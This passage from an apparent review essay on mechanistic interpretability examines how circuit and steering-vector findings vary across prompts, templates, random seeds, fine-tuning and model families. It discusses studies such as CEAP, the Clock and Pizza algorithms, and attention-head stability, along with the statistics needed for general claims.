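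They call the new method CEAP, for conductance-based edge attribution patching. To test it, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. On subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification and later years, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of the older method, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP gives researchers a steadier estimate of the averaged circuit, just as scanning more people gives a steadier average in brain imaging, but it does not reduce the differences between prompts.

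### Circuits that depend on the template

Wu and colleagues studied those differences by scoring every connection separately on each of 1,000 prompts and building a circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but almost not at all between groups. Template also affected the circuits for the other two tasks, including in Pythia-160M, although many of the circuits for later years blended together without clear boundaries.

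Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They add that researchers who change a model's behaviour by intervening on a task's circuit can't be sure what will happen with a prompt template they haven't tried.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself establish that their mechanisms differ. Makou and colleagues showed that circuits can look different and do the same job. But Wu and colleagues report one pair of prompts where the circuit from one failed badly on the other. They measured performance as the probability of verbs with the correct number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong number.

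| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the sentence about senators made the wrong form of the verb more likely in the sentence about teachers. The circuit from the teachers sentence still favoured the right form in the senators sentence. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often circuits fail in this way.

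This result is stronger evidence against using one prompt's circuit on another than against task circuits in general. A larger circuit can cover several templates by combining their routes, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did for two whole tasks. But it may not include the route for a template nobody tested.

One possible remedy is to train models in which most weights are zero, which earlier work found to have smaller circuits. A model with room for only one circuit might use it for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on models trained on code. In a task about closing quotation marks, circuits for different templates had a mean overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one. Making the models even sparser did increase the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks, so the models may only have been reusing the same parts for unrelated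 tasks.

### Do small denominators explain the extreme scores?

Wu and colleagues found that sample-wise variance persists even when each prompt has its own circuit, so it isn't mainly caused by an averaged circuit suiting some prompts better than others. They built a separate circuit of about 826 connections for each prompt in one template and measured unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1. Unfaithfulness was low on most prompts but reached about 20 on one.

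On the same prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while some larger circuits reached about 80. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by luck, and adding correct connections can then make the match worse. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues also scored each circuit by the worst unfaithfulness found at its own size or any larger size.

The extreme values mostly came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero. Faithfulness divides by that effect, so a small error produces a huge ratio. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on prompts with small effects. The researchers concluded that the variation in faithfulness from prompt to prompt is largely harmless.

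They also explain why the ratio gets worse even though the gap shrinks. When the model's effect is larger, its most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly more. The minor connections that the circuit leaves out therefore account for a larger share of the total on a prompt with a small effect. These patterns held for most templates and circuit sizes in two small models. For the task about later years, the gap grew with the effect and then shrank, and the researchers excluded the top 30% of the range of effects from that part of the analysis.

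In the three-prompt example, unfaithfulness is 80 times as large on prompt 3 (4.0) as on prompt 1 (0.05), because the full model's effect is 20 times smaller and the gap is four times as large. The small denominator therefore accounts for most of the extreme score, but prompt 3 would still have the largest error without it. Prompt 3 is an exception to the usual trend, in which the gap shrinks along with the effect.

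The error on prompt 3 also matters more than the gap in logits suggests. If the choice is only between the right and the wrong name, a logit difference of 0.2 gives the right name a probability of 55%, and −0.6 gives it 35%. The circuit is therefore off by 20 percentage points and favors the opposite name from the model. On prompts 1 and 2, a gap of 0.2 changes the probability by less than half a point. An error of a given size in logits changes the probability most when the model is nearly undecided, and a pooled score gives those prompts the least weight.

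Wu and colleagues prefer the pooled score partly because it gives less weight to prompts with small effects. This is reasonable for judging how much of the model's total effect a circuit recovers, but poor for predicting which answer the model will give.

A small denominator can't explain the result for the necklace sentence, either. The model's logit was 17.8 for "Stephen", the correct name, and at most 14.3 for "Jacob". That difference of at least 3.4 is close to the model's average for the task. The circuit's logit for "Jacob" was higher than its logit for "Stephen" by at least 6.7, which puts its logit difference more than 10 below the model's. That circuit came from largely manual work on a whole task, whereas Wu and colleagues studied circuits built for a single prompt or template. Their explanation may well hold for most extreme ratios, but someone has to check the logit differences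 before division to know which low scores are harmless.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

The same question arises when researchers use an average to change a model's behaviour. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the residual stream while the model runs, in order to make some behaviour more likely. The common method, contrastive activation addition, starts with questions that have one answer showing the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each question i, researchers record the model's activity with each answer and subtract, which gives a difference dᵢ. The steering vector is the average:

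v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

By construction, the differences point in the direction of v on average, since the mean of dᵢ · v is v · v, which is positive. But many of them can still point the other way. In one dimension, for example, differences of 3, 3, −1 and −1 average to 1, though half of them are negative.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering vectors on individual prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattering the user or accepting correction, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each prompt, they varied the strength of the vector from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that prompt.

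Every dataset contained prompts with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the prompts had them. In some datasets the slopes formed two clusters on either side of the median, so few prompts had slopes close to it.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomly assigned the desired answer to option A or B, so the training data favoured neither. Even so, the vectors worked better in some datasets when the desired answer was A, and in others when it was B. A vector meant to represent a behaviour may therefore also partly represent the letter of the answer. In many datasets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

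Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using 250 prompts to compute each vector and 500 new ones to test it. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven produced vectors that worked on average but moved about a third of the test prompts in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Random effects would also move half the prompts the wrong way, so for the least steerable behaviours the average doesn't help predict which way a new prompt will move.

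More training data wouldn't fix this, because the average was already precise. With 200 to 500 training prompts, vectors from different samples were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means exactly the same direction). Behaviours whose individual differences dᵢ pointed in similar directions had larger effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better where activity for the two kinds of answer hardly overlapped along the vector. Researchers could check both properties with data they already have before using a vector.

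Braun's master's thesis on the same datasets and model, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), argues that the method is too simple because it adds the same vector to every prompt, while many behaviours may not correspond to any single direction in the model's activity. Both studies tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply to methods that tailor the change to each prompt.

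Studying each case separately doesn't remove every difficulty. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that where causal tests locate a fact in a model hardly predicts where researchers can successfully edit it. Restoring a component's activity during one run is a different intervention from permanently changing its weights, so a good measurement of one need not predict the other, even without averaging.

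### What a prediction about single prompts should report

Brain imaging researchers can state how much a correlation of 0.16 improves predictions about one person, because they can compare those predictions with guessing. A claim that a circuit or a steering vector predicts what happens on single prompts needs a similar comparison, on prompts that were not used to find it. Since circuits depend on templates, some of the test prompts should use new templates, not just new names in the old ones.

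A single number is not enough to describe the errors. For a circuit, a researcher can report the spread of the gaps between circuit and model, before any division, and the share of prompts on which the two give different answers. For a steering vector, a researcher can report the spread of the effects and the share of prompts on which the effect went in the wrong direction.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how many prompts a researcher must test to assess a circuit's worst cases. The chance that n random prompts all miss the worst 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So a researcher who tests 59 prompts can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of all such prompts have an error larger than the largest one found. With 1,282 prompts, the 52nd-largest error gives the same assurance and is usually a much tighter limit. This assurance covers only prompts from the same source, so testing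 on a dataset with eight objects doesn't show what the circuit does with a ninth.

The simplest baseline for a circuit is to predict the full model's average effect on every prompt. In the three-prompt example, that average is 2.73, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the circuit. By this standard, the circuit predicts well how strongly the model prefers an answer, which a reader could not learn from either 0.90 or −0.33.

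The circuit predicts the full model's answer on two of the three prompts, but always guessing that the model is right works on all three. That guess is also hard to beat on real prompts for indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To do better, a circuit would have to identify some of the remaining 0.7% without wrongly flagging too many of the other prompts.

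## Does a mechanism found in one model hold in another?

A finding about one network holds for all its identical copies, but it may not hold for a network from another training run. Even so, a researcher who describes a circuit in GPT-2 small usually hopes other networks have it too.

### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, stated this hope as a hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Few researchers dispute that networks trained on natural images develop much the same first layer, which detects edges and stripes at various angles. The essay argues that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for the resemblance to stop at the first.

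In four networks with different designs, Olah and colleagues found neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to the same pictures but detect different things. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. A proper test would identify the same features in several layers of several networks, then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each network.

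If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every network. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

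### One algorithm, different heads

Some of the best evidence for universality in language models comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied the Pythia models, which come in many sizes, with 154 checkpoints each, saved over 300 billion tokens of training. For four tasks, including indirect object identification, they found a circuit at every checkpoint in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

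Different heads did the same job at different points in training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role late in training, just as a head six layers later took over. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

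To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how Pythia-160M did the task at the end of training. The main steps resembled those in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. Copy suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers computed:

importance = effect of ablating the step's heads / effect of ablating all heads that could do the step

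The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name mover and copy suppression heads. They stayed stable at later checkpoints even as individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger Pythia models.

Some details did vary. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression heads help with the task in Pythia but work against the right answer in GPT-2 small. Larger models also tend to have larger circuits.

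This is good evidence that the algorithm persists, but a score of 50% or 70% means a model could also be reaching the answer in other ways. The scores also measure only the steps found in one model, so they could miss a second algorithm running alongside the first. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and that all their models share an architecture and training data.

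### Tests on other and larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models of similar size from different training pipelines: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, then disabled them. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points.

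| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Five name mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different group of heads matters most in each model. Xu also tested three other tasks and found that no two of the 12 combinations of model and task shared a most important group that had a similar effect in both.

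However, the three models may have more in common than the table suggests. A head can attend to the right name and still lower that name's score, which might be why accuracy rose when Xu disabled Pythia's name mover candidates. When Xu disabled these together with the S-inhibition candidates, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to score the wrong name higher, so at least some of these heads matter, as Tigges and colleagues' account would predict.

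Xu's measurements are also open to doubt. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, but Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences. Unless someone explains the discrepancy, the results for the other models need replication.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In each model, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores for each task, then measured how much these sets of neurons overlapped for every pair of tasks. This gave them a table of overlaps for each model, and they could compare the tables without knowing which neuron in one model corresponds to which in another.

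The tables were similar, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. This means that if one pair of tasks overlaps more than another pair in one model, it also does so in a second model about 85% of the time. On average, tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disabling one task's neurons reduced accuracy by about 26% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

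The same tasks therefore share neurons in all six models, but those neurons could still do different things in each model. Two models might each use one set of neurons for all arithmetic but add numbers by different methods. The neurons might also be in different places. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that the layers representing the structure of computer code come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model.

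### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks provide the clearest example of different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.

They describe two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

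The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the clock. All pairs with the same sum, such as 10 and 3 or 11 and 2, have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums are different.

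The two algorithms therefore leave different traces in the logit of the right answer. For numbers a and b, and a constant w that depends on how the network spaces the numbers around the circle:

Clock: the logit does not depend on a − b

Pizza: the logit is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|

In one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits contributed by each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Using several circles with different spacings compensated for the weakness with pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle. The network got 33% of sums right with only one circle and 91% with three.

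The algorithm a network learned depended mostly on how much it could use attention. Networks with strong attention tended to learn Clock, and those with weak attention learned Pizza. Some seemed to combine the two, and only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in a circle. All of these networks reached 100% accuracy on new sums, so accuracy could not be used to tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues also mention differences between random starting points, but their main experiments varied the design as well, so the results don't show how much chance alone contributes.

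In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each neuron in these networks responds to a group of possible answers, and combining enough groups leaves only the right one. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with up to four layers, including Clock and Pizza networks.

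Describing mechanisms more abstractly always makes them look more alike, so a claim of universality means little unless it specifies the level of description. McCracken and colleagues' version of the claim predicts that the number of different spacings a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, and their experiments confirmed this. But predicting which sums a network will answer with the lowest confidence still requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

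Earlier general accounts have also been challenged. McCracken and colleagues report that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks use the same algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations (reorderings of a list). Another team later trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

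The closest equivalent to a second person from the same population is a network with the same design and training data but a different random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples. Mehrer and colleagues reported in 2020 that image-recognition networks that differed only in their seeds formed different internal representations.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, 50 times each for those with up to eight layers and five times each for those with 12. For each head in one run, they measured how closely its attention on 100 prompts matched that of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the score of the best match. They then averaged these scores over runs.

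Heads in the middle layers matched worst across runs. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity (1 is a perfect match) was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. Training with AdamW, which limits the growth of weights, made heads in the deeper models more alike across runs but barely affected performance.

The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were, which may help explain why networks with different heads behave similarly. The comparison is rough, though, because Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for the stream and the heads.

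The score of 0.70 is an average over prompts and runs. A head might have a similarity of 0.70 in each of the other runs, which would mean that every network has a variant of it. Or it might have a similarity of 1.0 in half of them and 0.4 in the rest, which would mean that some networks have the head and others don't.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports splits of this kind in networks' capabilities. In one experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim does bark" becomes "Does the dog that can swim bark?" The other rule relies on word order, for instance by moving the first auxiliary, which would give "Can the dog that swim does bark?" On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores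 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the other.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models with different seeds in each setting. Most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, both groups would have averaged about 70%, which is close to the score of a typical three-layer model but not to that of any six-layer model. Similarly, the neuron made by averaging the one-spike neurons fired three spikes.

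Zhao and colleagues found the same thing when they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly as the models grew, but at many sizes the individual models split into one group that did well and another that did badly. Much of the smooth rise came from a growing share of successful runs. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a gradual improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

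These experiments measured behaviour, but the split between the two grammar rules is also a difference in mechanism. Splits like this may be uncommon in ordinary language modelling. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Training was highly consistent across seeds, although some runs were outliers. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' overall training loss did not form clusters, even when their scores on a particular ability did. Two networks can therefore have similar training loss when only one of them has learned a given skill.

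### What it means for two circuits to be the same

Head numbers are arbitrary, so researchers can't make a general claim just by naming a head. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that they have to specify what kind of correspondence they are claiming. He proposes five kinds, which he calls axes.

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are a good example. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. At "Smith", a previous-token head records that the word before was "Mary". At the second "Mary", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Smith" as the next word.

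| Axis | Question | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the heads do the same job? | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | Do they form at a similar point in training? | Yes, after roughly 2–5 billion tokens |
| Positional | Are they in similar layers? | Yes, at similar relative depths |
| Relational | Do they work with the same kinds of components? | Yes, with previous-token heads |
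| Configurational | Do their weights have a similar geometry? | Trott knew of no tests |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other kinds of correspondence make the claim more specific, and each can fail without the others failing. Tigges and colleagues' results, for instance, support functional and developmental correspondence for name mover heads, even though the particular heads change.

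Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. He measured how much each head attended to the previous token in ordinary English stories at 16 points in training. The heads formed at about the same time in every run, usually after about 2 billion tokens. Between runs of the same size, the curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99, and between different sizes 0.95. (Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the similar timing is better evidence than these figures.)

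The heads' locations were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, so an average position of 3.5 would be wrong for every seed. Trott did not disable any heads to see what they contribute, so his study shows only where they attend.

He considers the objection that automated tools will soon find circuits in any new model from scratch, so nobody will need to generalise from one model to another. He replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results. The objection seems right, though, for a company that wants to check one deployed system. A theory of generalisation is more useful for predictions about models that don't exist yet, since no tool can examine them.

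### The same model after fine-tuning

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, so by his definition fine-tuning produces a new instance. But a fine-tuned model is much closer to the original than a retrained one is, because its training starts from the original's weights. Every head starts out doing what it did in the original, so researchers can compare heads with the same number in the two models. In this respect, a fine-tuned model is more like the same person after learning something new than like a second person.

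In a 2024 study, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to versions of it fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic. The task was entity binding, tested with sentences about the contents of boxes. Largely the same circuit did the task in all the models, by tracking the position of the correct item. The fine-tuned versions that did better improved mainly because they handled this positional information better.

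Some circuits may not survive fine-tuning. In Pythia-160M, heads swapped roles during a single training run, even though the data did not change. Zhao and colleagues show that models trained from the same original can also end up with different abilities. They made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer in each with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All versions of a model three times as large learned the format from the same mixture.

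Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't randomise any layers, so it probably causes less divergence than this. Researchers can check with a transfer test, which measures how faithful the original circuit is in the fine-tuned model. They can't run that test between two separately trained models until someone has worked out which heads correspond.

### How many models a general claim rests on

Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in every one of n models. If the models are an independent random sample from some population, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 0.05^(1/n) of the population has the mechanism. This lower bound is 5% for one model, 37% for three, 61% for six, and 94% for 50.

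Many studies of mechanisms examine only one model in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which follows how a model's structure develops during training, describes one seed in its main text and gives partial results for three more in an appendix. The researchers had not looked at those three as closely and did not know why they differed from the first.

The calculation also assumes independence, which is harder to achieve with models than with people. Researchers studying people try to recruit unrelated participants or adjust for relatives, but most language models are related to one another. All the Pythia models in Tigges and colleagues' study share an architecture and training data, and two of Xu's three models share their data and much of their design. Trott adds that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they aren't a representative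 sample of possible models either.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a researcher measures something, such as the importance of name mover heads, in R training runs from each of F model families. If V_family is the variance between families and V_run is the variance between runs within a family, the uncertainty in the overall average is:

variance of the average = V_family / F + V_run / (F × R)

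Ooi and colleagues' formula for brain scans has the same form, with people in place of families and minutes of scanning in place of runs. More runs per family, like longer scans, reduce only the second term. If both variances are 1, nine runs from one family give a variance of 1.11, while three runs from each of three families give 0.44. With a single family, the variance can't fall below 1, however many runs are added.

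By this reasoning, Trott's 36 networks are good evidence about what happens when someone trains a Pythia model again, but they count as only one observation about model families. Han and colleagues compared six large models but not repeated training runs of each, so they can't separate differences between families from differences due to chance.

Models that share data and design are also more likely to share mechanisms. Finding a mechanism in two such models is therefore weak evidence that it is universal, but finding it in only one of them is strong evidence that it is not. This makes the grammar experiment especially important, because its models learned different rules despite having the same design and data. The experiment was small, however, and larger models may vary less. In Trott's study, for instance, the timing of previous-token heads was more similar between larger models than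 between smaller ones.

Researchers who only want to describe the models in use today can worry less about independence, because those models also share much of their design and data. But because they are so similar, many of them could change together. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, adjusting how much a network could use attention was enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other. If developers widely adopted a change with such an effect, a finding that had held in every earlier model could fail in most of the new ones.
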